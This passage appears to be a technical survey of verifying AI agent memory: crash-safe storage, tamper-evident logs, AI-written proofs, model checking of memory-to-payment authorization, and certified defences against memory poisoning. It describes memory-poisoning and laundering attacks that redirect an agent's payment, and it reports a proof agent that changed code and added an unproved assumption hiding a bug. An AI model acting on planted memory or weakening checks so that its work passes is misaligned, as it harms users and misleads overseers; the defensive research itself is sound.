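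In 2015, FSCQ became the first file system with a machine-checked proof of this kind. It took a few researchers about a year and a half, including time to learn the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq).

More recently, *PoWER Never Corrupts* (2025) presented CapybaraKV, a verified key-value store, which keeps each item under a name. The method expresses crash safety in ordinary contracts by giving every function that writes to storage a precondition that the caller must prove the store could recover from a crash during the write. The proof takes less than a minute to check, and CapybaraKV is about as fast as similar unverified stores. It also detects data that the storage hardware has corrupted. However, it runs on persistent memory, a special kind of hardware, and does not provide the search by meaning that memcp gets from sqlite-vec.

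The most complete result also covers the operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small teaching system whose file system was the model for FSCQ's features. The proof covers the disk driver, several processors working at once and a power failure at any moment. It applies to the compiled bytes of the kernel (the core of the operating system) rather than its source code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The theorem implies that text saved to a file before a restart is still there afterwards. But the proof does not show that the system ever responds, or that one program can't learn another's data.

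### Tampering, rollback and false content

Crash safety protects against accidents. An attacker with access to the disk can replace an entry with a perfectly well-formed false one. Saidi's signed records, linked by their fingerprints, expose this kind of change. They are an example of a hash chain:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th record, H is the function that computes fingerprints, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. The argument for the chain assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Suppose two histories of equal length end in the same *h*<sub>n</sub>. Then their last records must be equal, and so must the fingerprints *h*<sub>n−1</sub>. Repeating this step back to the start shows that the two histories are identical. Anyone who kept the latest fingerprint can therefore detect whether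 an attacker has changed 2093 to 4471 in an early record.

In a long chain, checking one old record means recomputing every fingerprint after it. A Merkle log avoids this by arranging the fingerprints in a tree. The software computes a fingerprint for each record, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and continues until only one, the root, remains. To show that the Harlow record is in the log, the software supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree, and the auditor uses them to recompute the root. This takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* fingerprints for *n* records, so a million records need 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. MemLineage, a design for agent memory, uses a log of this kind.

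As with Saidi's signatures, neither structure helps against a notice that was false when the agent saved it, because false records get fingerprints too. An investigator can still use the log later to prove that the agent read the notice on a certain web page in March.

Another attack, called a rollback attack, leaves every record intact. Suppose the user corrects 4471 back to 2093 in April, and the attacker then replaces the whole store with a copy from March. All the fingerprints in the old copy match, so the attack can only be detected with information that the attacker cannot replace.

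Memoir, a system for running programs on a computer whose other software may be hostile, keeps that information in a small protected memory. This memory holds a fingerprint of all the requests so far and a secret key. Each time a program's state leaves the protected area, Memoir uses the key to compute a code that ties the state to the current history. The copy from March would have a valid code, but that code would match an outdated history, so Memoir would reject the copy.

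Douceur, Lorch and colleagues explain in *Memoir* why they did not specify that a program never returns to an earlier state. Some programs do so legitimately, as when a developer restores an older version of an agent's notes. They instead described an ideal service that takes one request at a time and moves from its current state to the next. They then proved that their detailed design only behaves in ways that the ideal service could. The proofs contain 74 theorems and 5,816 steps, which they wrote by hand and checked with a program.

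That program could not yet check the last step of an argument by induction, so Douceur and colleagues had to confirm it themselves. They assumed that fingerprints never coincide and that an attacker can neither change the protected memory nor read its key. The theorems cover the design, written in the specification language TLA+, not the running code. They also do not rule out an attacker stopping the memory from working altogether.

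### How AI changes the cost of a proof

Until recently, most software went unverified because writing the proofs took too much work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, and updating them after adding one feature took the developers about a person-year. More automatic tools need less work but are fragile. At Amazon Web Services, code that had passed the verifier stopped passing after small edits that seemed unrelated to the proof. Both problems would be serious for agent memory, because its developers change it often.

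Donaldson dates a clear jump in AI's ability to write proofs to late 2025, and the published success rates fit this. In a 2025 study cited by *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), language models proved 38 per cent of the theorems they were given from FSCQ. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 theorems in the reglang library. Earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one in eight.

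*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system produced the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used cryptographic library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The original developers had spent five months on the proof with three people. People still supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, and the AI system's proof shows only that the code satisfies them.

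The work on xv6 is closer to what a verified memory store would need. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished it in 102 days, including the time to build their proof method, and paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions plus the cost of rented computers. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof development has about 1.6 million. They also found 11 bugs in xv6. In one, a write that failed halfway left a file whose contents could later revert on their own. FSCQ took a year and a half and its proof covers far less, though the comparison is rough because both teams also had to develop their methods.

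Maintaining proofs now takes less work as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the agent typically needed 35 minutes per update. Most of these updates only dealt with code that had moved to a different address. When a function's behaviour changed too, the update took 12.2 hours. These figures therefore don't show how much work a new feature like the one in seL4 would take today. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) still lists reusing proofs after a design change as an open problem for data systems.

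Other results are more modest. *KVerus* (2026) succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks that fit in a single file but 51 per cent of tasks from larger projects. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6 per cent on proofs from seL4. Experts using that system had to write 71 per cent less of the proofs themselves. According to *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), the best agent in another test solved over 80 per cent of 849 tasks from verified Rust projects. The tests differ in difficulty and in the models used, so the percentages can't be ranked.

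A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But the proof assistant doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used AI agents to build and verify a system down to the chip design in five weeks. It makes the same distinction, arguing that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust.

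Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran into this problem with crash safety. At one stage their agents proved a theorem about restarts that assumed the disk returned to its original contents every time. The theorem was correct but useless, since a store that forgot everything at each restart would have satisfied it. An agent had noted the flaw in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it all and learned of the flaw only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. Another agent, unable to prove that a function was correct, changed the code and added an unproved assumption that hid a bug it hadn't noticed.

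People can catch such errors by reading the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are much shorter than the proof. For the main xv6 theorem, these definitions take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. In mathematics, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) counted 20.6 megabytes of AI-written proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements. One statement whose meaning was disputed was only 223 lines long and quick to read, but it used its own definitions instead of existing ones from the standard library, so a reader had to judge whether the two sets of definitions meant the same thing.

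Aiello's week on memcp followed a similar pattern. The agent proved the ordinary code on its first attempt, and he spent most of his own effort on the contracts for the outside libraries. If he aimed for Gold, agents could probably write many of the proofs, but he would still have to decide which properties to prove.

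## Model checking the path from a stored memory to an action

Verified storage would return the Harlow note exactly as the agent saved it, including the false account number. Whether the note can cause a payment depends on the combined behavior of the programs that save, rewrite and retrieve entries and the gate that permits or refuses the agent's tool calls. The attack can succeed even if each of these works as its programmer intended. Model checking suits this problem because it tries the steps in every possible order.

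### The pipeline as a state machine

Louck models the pipeline in TLA+. A TLA+ model consists of variables, whose values make up the state, and actions, which are the steps the system may take. In a simplified version of Louck's model, the variable mem holds a few slots, each empty or containing one entry. The model stores each entry's origin, whether its text looks harmless, whether a link to its source survives, and whether trusted sources have vouched for it ("elevated" it). It doesn't store the text itself. The variables acted and actedBy record whether the agent has taken a consequential action, such as a payment, and which slot caused it.

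An action combines a guard, which is a condition on the current state, with a description of the next state. Names with a prime mark stand for the new values. A payment caused by slot *i* looks like this:

Act(*i*): Allowed(*i*) ∧ acted′ = true ∧ actedBy′ = *i* ∧ mem′ = mem

The payment can happen only if Allowed(*i*) is true, and it leaves the memory unchanged. *Modeling B-trees in TLA+* uses the same pattern for a key-value store, where the response to an insertion can occur only after a matching request. Louck's model has three other actions. Write fills an empty slot, Paraphrase changes an entry's text and can erase the link to its source, and Elevate records that trusted sources support an entry.

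The security invariant is:

if acted, then mem[actedBy] is not of untrusted origin, or it is elevated, or the user has freshly authorised this action

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, starts with an empty store and computes every state that one action can produce. It does the same from each new state until no more appear, and checks the invariant in all of them. Suppose the gate allows a payment whenever the entry looks harmless and has no link to an untrusted source. TLC then finds this path:

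| Step | Origin of the entry | Text | Link to the web page | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | untrusted | suspicious | present | none |
| Paraphrase | untrusted | harmless | erased | none |
| Act | untrusted | harmless | erased | to 4471 |

The last row violates the invariant. Louck calls the middle step laundering, and it happens easily in practice. Xu and colleagues tested six summarising models on tasks from AgentDojo, a suite of tests for attacks on agents. In at least 95.8 per cent of cases, the models made outside content look like the user's own history.

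### Authority that follows origin

Louck's design, TMA-NM (June 2026), makes the gate depend on an entry's origin rather than its wording. When the agent writes an entry, a program outside the language model, called the monitor, labels it according to the channel the text came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may cause consequential actions. The agent's own notes may inform the agent but may not cause such actions. Untrusted entries have no authority, although the agent may mention them in an answer.

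A derived entry inherits the least trusted origin among its sources, so the merged Harlow entry stays untrusted however the consolidation job words it. The monitor can't observe what happens inside a tool, so it also gives a tool's output the least trusted origin among the inputs. If the agent passes the web notice through the company's own translation software, the translation is untrusted too.

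An untrusted value can direct a payment only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises the payment. Independent sources must have separate identities and administrators and must not draw on the same data. The company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank could count as two such sources, but copies of the web notice don't count, even if there are ten of them. The user's authorisation covers a single use of one tool, for one account and amount, so a confirmation of 4471 for the rent can't be reused for Harlow's invoice. The rule that Jiang and colleagues prove would allow that reuse.

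### Three theorems about a small model

Louck states three theorems about a model with three slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources:

- Insufficiency: a gate that decides from an entry's text, or from a derivation link that depends on the text, can reach a state that violates the invariant.
- Necessity: if the monitor stops fixing origins at the time of writing, the model can reach a violation.
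- Sufficiency: with the full design, none of the 3,270 reachable states violates the invariant.

The insufficiency theorem is too broad as worded. A gate that refuses everything also fits the description, because its decision is a constant function of the text, and it never violates the invariant. TLC can only show that the particular gates in the model fail. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more careful general result by hand. For any authoriser that sees text but not who wrote it:

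*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>L</sub> is the probability that the gate accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> is the same probability for an attacker's record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose 90 per cent of genuine notices from a bank carry a letterhead, 60 per cent of forged ones do, and the genuine and forged notices don't differ otherwise. The distance is then 0.3, so a gate that accepts 90 per cent of the genuine notices must accept at least 60 per cent of the forgeries. If attackers copy genuine notices perfectly, the gate must accept both kinds equally often.

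The necessity theorem shows only that TMA-NM fails without labels fixed when a memory is written. Another design might not need them. For example, a gate that asked the user to authorise every payment would satisfy the same invariant without labels.

### From three slots to any number

A real store holds far more than three entries. To extend the sufficiency theorem to larger stores, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a property that every action preserves. TLC can check that the actions preserve it by starting from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the system can never reach, and trying each action once.

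The security invariant would fail this check by itself. It holds in a state where acted is true, actedBy is 2, and slot 2 is empty, because an empty slot has no untrusted origin. The system can't reach this state, since an empty slot can't cause a payment. But if Write then puts the web note in slot 2, the model records that an untrusted entry caused a payment. Louck's inductive invariant excludes that first state by requiring that the slot that caused an action is not empty. It also requires every variable to have a value of the right type and actedBy to name a slot exactly when acted is true. With these additions, TLC found no action that broke the invariant.

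That check was still for three slots. Louck makes the argument for any number of slots and sessions by hand:

- Write only fills empty slots, so it can't alter the entry behind an earlier action.
- Paraphrase changes only the text and the link, and the gate reads neither.
- Elevate requires two independent trusted sources, so it can't elevate a value that only untrusted entries support.
- Act can happen only if the new action satisfies the security invariant.

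None of these reasons depends on the number of slots. The argument is short and looks right, but no program has checked it. Louck leaves a complete proof in a proof assistant to future work.

It also covers only these four actions. Write never overwrites an entry, whereas agents often edit their notes in place. No action merges two entries, and Paraphrase does not change an entry's origin, so the model assumes that origins are inherited correctly. If a bug in the consolidation code gave the merged Harlow entry the user's label, the theorem would still hold for the model but would not protect the company. Louck reduces this gap a little by testing the real monitor on every case in a small range, including 120 configurations of the rule for actions and 64 sets of supporting sources.

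### A guard that repeats the requirement

The guard on Act applies the security invariant to the entry that is about to cause the payment, so every payment satisfies the invariant when it happens. This is clear without a model checker. TLC adds the assurance that the other actions can't undermine the guard. It would have caught a design that let the attacker change an entry's origin, elevate the entry with planted copies, or replace it after the payment.

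This is a useful check on the design, but the guard also relies on information about which entry caused the payment and where that entry came from. Real software has to work out both facts, which are built into the model.

### The benchmark

Louck also tested TMA-NM and four alternatives with eight language models from six vendors. The scenarios cover twelve fields, such as payroll and healthcare, and actions such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. In a direct attack, the agent stores the attacker's text unchanged. In a laundered attack, the text passes through the agent's summary or a trusted tool, or the attacker plants several copies that appear to confirm one another. The table gives percentages over all eight models.

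| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Legitimate action allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate action allowed without asking, no trusted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the text | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation links | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control for one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

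TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of each kind has an upper end of 2 per cent. Its gate takes about 1.3 microseconds per decision, while a language model that judges the text takes about two seconds.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Louck implemented each defence in this comparison as a fixed rule. The rule for information-flow control treats the stored memory as clean and allows everything, so its row matches the one for no defence. When a rule allows everything, the success rates mainly measure how often the models attempted the attacker's action. TMA-NM's zero follows from its rule once the labels are correct, and here the monitor assigned them correctly. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, notes that Promptfoo did not rerun the experiments.

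A test with Mem0, a memory framework used in real products, is more informative because Mem0 rewrites the entries it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as the undefended agent. The labels survived because the monitor keeps them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrites. Another test varied how strictly a language model screened the entries. The model stopped every laundered attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all the legitimate actions, it missed 25.9 per cent of the laundered attacks.

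The 100 per cent figure for legitimate actions covers only those with enough trusted support. If Harlow had really moved its account but the change appeared only on its website, the user would have to confirm the payment. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist for routine actions. TMA-NM's inheritance rule also resembles the whole-history labels that blocked nearly all useful actions in Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, so it could block many more useful actions in a store whose summaries mix many sources.

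### Finding the entry behind a payment

When a language model requests a payment to account 4471, the request doesn't show which memory entry the number came from. Louck's algorithm checks the entries the agent retrieved for untrusted ones that "push" the value. If it finds none, it allows the payment, so an untrusted entry that it misses can still cause harm.

Each scenario in the main benchmark fixes the origins, so this difficulty doesn't arise. In a supporting study, Louck's software instead compared text to decide which entries had influenced a value. None of the study's 4,032 attack runs succeeded against TMA-NM, but Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value. For example, the web note might give the ending of Harlow's new account number as the old digits plus 2378. The model adds this to 2093 and gets 4471, a number that appears in no untrusted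 entry. The text comparison finds no match, and the payment goes through. Such a gate depends on content, so the insufficiency theorem's objection applies to it too.

Louck proposes fixing this by attaching an unforgeable token to each value and tracking it through the agent, but TMA-NM doesn't yet do this. Another option is to reverse the default, as Jiang and colleagues' rule does. The user would then see the calculated 4471, because it would match nothing they had typed or approved.

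But that rule lets a web page redirect Harlow's payment to Birch's account. Louck's algorithm would stop that payment if it detected that the page had promoted the account number. A designer could make a payment pass both checks, but this would require more confirmations.

### When the labels are wrong

Louck suggests protecting the labels that the theorems depend on by authenticating each channel, for instance by having tools sign their responses. A signature proves which tool sent the text but not who wrote it. If suppliers can edit their own records in a portal that the company treats as a trusted tool, an attacker with Harlow's password could enter 4471, and the portal would return that number with a valid signature. Fei and colleagues avoid this by deciding trust separately for each field of a tool's output, so text someone else wrote stays untrusted even when the tool is reliable.

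The requirement for two sources doesn't solve the problem either, because the algorithm applies it only when an untrusted entry pushes the value. If the compromised portal supplies 4471, the number already counts as trusted and needs no second source. Louck presents the requirement as a limit on the damage from one compromised tool. In tests with three models, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one supporting source, but 67 per cent succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones.

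Existing software can also mislabel text when no one has broken into it. When a conversation gets too long, coding agents replace its earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. A monitor that labelled all text in user messages "user" would give the highest authority to anything the summary had copied from a web page.

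They tested the effect on an authoriser, software that reads the user's request and derives from it which actions to allow. The user asked to pay the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as plain data. When the authoriser worked from the summary, it allowed the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one language model writing the rules and 59 per cent with another. It never allowed that account when it worked from the user's own words. Their remedy adds a cryptographic tag to each user message as it arrives and gives the authoriser only the tagged messages. It also checks the order and number of messages, since an attacker could otherwise replay an old request or leave out a cancellation.

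Labelling the sources correctly does not stop the agent from summarising them badly. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies errors that arise without an attacker. In one case, a buyer is allowed to purchase lunches and coffee from a supplier, and a later amendment allows only lunches. A summary that misses the amendment would still record permission to buy coffee, even if it used only trusted messages.

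### MemLineage's threshold on derivation links

MemLineage tries to limit how far distrust spreads by estimating how much each source influenced a new entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, sign every entry, keep a Merkle log, and give each link from a parent entry *p* to a derived entry *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content. A derived entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

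trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

An untrusted label survives along any chain in which every link exceeds τ. The proof is by induction. If an entry is untrusted and its link to the next entry exceeds τ, the maximum that sets the next entry's label includes the untrusted level, so the next entry is also untrusted.

The theorem doesn't show that the weights are right. A second language model can estimate them. Suppose it gives the first rewriting of the Harlow note a weight of 0.9, and each later rewriting 0.7 times the previous weight. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, that link no longer counts. If the entry has no other strong parent, MemLineage labels it trusted by default.

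Louck objects that an attacker can influence these estimates through the text and so erase the link. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk. In their tests, the harmful action went through after five rewrites, and also when the weight of the untrusted parent fell to 0.2 or the agent didn't record the parent.

The objection is weaker against the setting that Ouyang and Hou used for their main results, which gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1. No wording can lower that weight, and the effect is close to TMA-NM's inheritance. With this setting, MemLineage stopped all three attacks in a scripted test, while signatures alone stopped one. In AgentDojo, with an agent set up to trust tool output, attacks succeeded on all six banking tasks without MemLineage and on none with it. An unrecorded parent remains a problem for both designs, because TMA-NM's monitor also needs a record of what went into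 a summary before it can label the summary.

MemLineage has a strict mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but this also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly. Louck tried a comparable default on a simplified version of such a system. The default stopped all laundering through summaries but also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear, and 74 per cent of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

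Ouyang and Hou also offer an alternative to refusing. If the gate rejects 4471 and a trusted record lists Harlow's account as 2093, the software can substitute that number and let the payment proceed. In 13 test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, checking and repairing individual values completed 9 of the intended actions, while blocking every sensitive action with untrusted text in its context completed none. The repaired payment would go to the wrong account if Harlow really had changed banks.

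## Statistical guarantees for retrieval by similarity

A gate like Louck's controls what a retrieved entry may cause, but not which entries the agent retrieves. Many agents select entries using an embedding model like memcp's, which turns each text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. When the user writes "pay Harlow's invoice", the software embeds the request, computes its cosine similarity to the stored entries, and passes the *k* most similar entries to the language model.

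Retrieval by similarity can find a useful entry that shares no words with the request. It can also be exploited, because a note that an attacker writes to resemble the expected question will score highly. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, cites an attack that succeeded 62 per cent of the time with a single poisoned entry in a database of about 23,000.

### Close entries and relevant entries

Closeness has an exact specification:

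sim(*q*, *e*) ≥ sim(*q*, *e*′) for every returned entry *e* and every entry *e*′ left out

Here *q* is the request and sim is the cosine similarity. The web note with 4471 and the user's entry with 2093 are both about Harlow's bank account, so they may be almost equally close to the request. A search that returns only the web note can satisfy the specification.

Specifying relevance would mean stating which entries are relevant to each request. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) represents this as a table with a row for each request and a column for each entry, and examines how many numbers an embedding needs for relevant entries to rank first in every row. According to a theorem discussed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), if no request has more than *k* relevant entries, embeddings of 2*k* + 1 numbers can separate relevant entries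 from irrelevant ones. With at most two relevant entries per request, five numbers are enough for a store of any size, although the scores might differ by tiny amounts. The main obstacle is filling in the table, because nobody can write the rows for requests that users haven't made yet, and every new entry adds a column.

Researchers have therefore looked for a guarantee that isn't stated in terms of relevance: if at most *t* of the retrieved entries are poisoned, the agent gives the attacker's answer with probability at most δ.

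### A vote over random subsets

SMSR, Sharma's design, is meant to provide such a bound for a memory that the agent keeps writing to. First, a server signs each entry by using a secret key to compute a code from the entry's text, session and time. Retrieval ignores any entry without a valid code. This stops an attacker who writes directly to the database. In Sharma's tests, the success rate of such attacks fell from 93–100 per cent to zero. Signing would not stop the Harlow note, because the agent saved that note itself and the server would have signed it.

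To handle signed but false entries, SMSR retrieves *m* candidates, more than the language model will see at once. It draws *k* of them at random, has the model answer from those alone, and repeats this several times with new draws. A language model acting as judge labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The software returns the first answer that has the most common label.

Counting labels works better than counting identical answers. Runs without the poisoned entry may produce several wordings of "I don't know", which splits their votes, while the attacker's answer tends to be worded the same way each time. In a single pass over 15 test questions, the attacker won 93.3 per cent of the votes when the software compared wording and 13.3 per cent when it compared labels.

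The certificate follows from counting subsets. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If *t* of the *m* candidates are poisoned, the probability that a subset contains none of them is:

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

With 20 candidates, subsets of 5 and one poisoned entry, *p* is 15/20, so each run sees the poisoned entry with probability 0.25. Sharma assumes the worst, that every such run produces the attacker's answer. To get a majority of five runs, the attacker needs at least three:

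δ = 10(0.25)<sup>3</sup>(0.75)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.25)<sup>4</sup>(0.75) + (0.25)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.104

The same calculation for more poisoned entries shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

| Poisoned entries among 20 candidates | Chance that a run sees at least one | Bound on a malicious majority of 5 runs | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
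| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

The software makes its random draws after the attacker has written the entry, so the wording cannot improve the entry's chance of being drawn.

However, the bound applies to a single question, and a poisoned entry stays in the store. If the agent looks up Harlow's account again for each of twelve monthly invoices, the bound on the probability of at least one malicious answer rises to 73 per cent.

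A true entry is as likely to be left out of a subset as a false one. If only one of the 20 candidates contains 2093, it appears in a quarter of the subsets and reaches at least three of the five runs only 10.4 per cent of the time, so the agent would usually have to reply that it doesn't know Harlow's account. Retrieving 57 candidates to guard against three poisoned entries makes this worse, because a lone true entry would then appear in fewer than one subset in eleven.

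### Measured attack rates

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as its expense limits and data retention periods. The table gives the results when the attacker's entries had valid signatures. Each measured rate comes from 450 trials, with five runs and subsets of size 5. For the last column, the attacker used paraphrases of the false claim.

| Genuine entries in the store | Poisoned entries | Bound | Attack success | Attack success with paraphrases |
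|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from 5.8 to 10.9 per cent, so its upper end is just above the bound. The bound is much weaker in the small store because there are only 11 candidates after the attacker adds one entry, and nearly half the subsets contain that entry. The paraphrased attacks exceeded the bound in all three rows. This may be chance, since their confidence intervals include the bound, but the way SMSR counts votes could also explain it.

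In a more realistic test, the attacker could only talk to the agent, which then wrote the false claim into its own memory. SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent in 150 trials. In a separate comparison, a simpler defence without a certificate did at least as well. This defence answers once with the memory and once without, and keeps the answer produced without it if the two disagree. Attacks succeeded in 3.8 per cent of trials against this defence and 8.0 per cent against SMSR.

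With no attack, the agent answered 90 per cent of questions correctly both without a defence and with signatures alone, and 85 per cent with the vote added. Sharma ran only 80 such trials across four configurations. If each configuration got 20, the drop of 5 percentage points is one question. With the vote, each answer also takes ten calls to a language model instead of one.

### Three labels and a fallible judge

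Sharma's theorem limits the probability that the attacker wins a majority of the runs, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels, which may fall short of a majority. If seven runs produce three malicious answers, two correct ones and two that are neither, the algorithm returns "malicious", and the theorem doesn't cover this case. Sharma calculates a bound of 7.1 per cent for seven runs, which is the probability that the poisoned entry appears in at least four of them. For the algorithm as written, the argument supports a bound of 24.4 per cent, which is the probability that the entry appears in at least three.

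With five runs, two malicious answers can't win outright, but they can tie with two correct ones if the fifth answer is neither. The algorithm has no rule for ties. If the software always broke them in the attacker's favour, the bound for one poisoned entry would be 36.7 per cent instead of 10.4. Ties could therefore also have pushed the paraphrased attacks above their bounds.

A designer could repair this by requiring more than half of all the runs to agree. The judge is a more serious problem, because it receives only the question and an answer, and nothing in "Harlow's account ends in 4471" shows that the number is false. The experiments specified a correct answer and a malicious one for each question, but a company with a reliable list of its suppliers' accounts would not need a vote. If the judge could recognise malicious answers, the software could discard them, whereas SMSR returns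 one whenever "malicious" is the most common label.

The judge also belongs to the trusted base. Suppose it wrongly labels the attacker's answer "correct" and gives the clean runs the same label. The software then returns the first of the five answers, which comes from a subset with the poisoned entry 25 per cent of the time, so the proof's limit of 10.4 per cent no longer applies. Sharma had a second model relabel 84 answers, and the two judges agreed on 97.6 per cent of them. But two models can make the same mistake, and Sharma leaves answers written to deceive a judge for future work.

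Software could compare the digits of the account numbers directly, without a judge, and accept a number only if at least three of the five runs returned it. The bound of 10.4 per cent would then hold for one poisoned entry, but too few runs would usually agree for the agent to pay Harlow when only one entry contains the true number.

### Whether a content filter can have a certificate

Sharma justifies the signatures with a theorem that no deterministic filter based on an entry's content can have a useful worst-case certificate, because an attacker can always write an entry that passes. The theorem assumes that for any request and any similarity threshold, some fluent text is at least that similar to the request. The attacker adds a false claim to such a text.

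The proof covers less than the theorem states. It shows that the attacker's entry can reach a required similarity, but a filter may apply other tests. A filter that rejects every entry containing a digit would stop a note with "4471" in it, however similar the note was to the request. This isn't a practical defence, because it would also block 2093. The proof also assumes that a short false claim barely changes the embedding of a long text, which is plausible, but Sharma doesn't prove it for any particular embedding model.

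Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, describes a content filter that does have a certificate, under stated conditions. The filter compares each new entry with users' recent questions and rejects it if the similarity is unusually high. The attacker needs high similarity for the entry to be retrieved, so the entry in Sharma's proof is exactly the kind that this filter looks for. Gowda proves that small, continuous changes to an embedding that make the entry harder to detect also make it harder to retrieve. Detection is certain if:

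*s*<sub>poison</sub> − *s*<sub>genuine</sub> > κσ + η

Here *s*<sub>poison</sub> is the poisoned entry's similarity to the target question, and *s*<sub>genuine</sub> is the highest similarity of any genuine reference entry. σ is the standard deviation of the genuine scores, κ sets how strict the filter is, and η allows for error in calibrating it.

The condition fails for Harlow because the genuine entry with 2093 is about as similar to the question as the false one, so the left side is close to zero. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has not manipulated the record of recent questions. Real text changes by whole words, which can move an embedding in jumps. When Gowda replaced words with synonyms, the poisoned entries went undetected and the agent retrieved them almost as often as before.

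Content filters can therefore be certified, but only if poisoned and genuine entries differ measurably. Fei and colleagues' bound, which limits any gate by how well it can distinguish the two kinds of text, describes the difficulty more accurately than Sharma's theorem does.

### Certificates for fixed collections

The idea of voting to limit poisoned text predates SMSR. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which is for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In its basic form, the language model answers from each passage separately, so a corrupted passage can affect only one answer.

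For multiple-choice questions, the certificate is based on counting the passages that support each answer. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker replaces one. If six of the nine genuine passages support one answer and three support another, the attacker can raise the second count only to four. In general, the result is safe if the winner leads by more than the number of corrupted passages. For free text, RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers and composes a reply from the frequent ones. The certifier works out every set of frequent keywords the attacker could produce and checks the worst resulting reply.

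RobustRAG correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, when there was no attack. For 38 per cent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Their tests mostly allowed one corrupted passage in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent method with provable robustness, has a similar default of one poisoned text in eight.

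*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to compare the answers from each pair of documents and mark the pairs that contradict each other. It then keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. If the small model never errs and fewer than half the documents are corrupt, this set contains exactly the genuine ones. The theorem for a fallible model allows at most a fifth of the documents to be corrupt and limits the model's error rates. It also requires the number of documents to be "large enough", but gives no figure showing that the ten used in the main tests are enough. For larger collections, *ReliabilityRAG* draws random subsets and compares the resulting answers, much as SMSR does.

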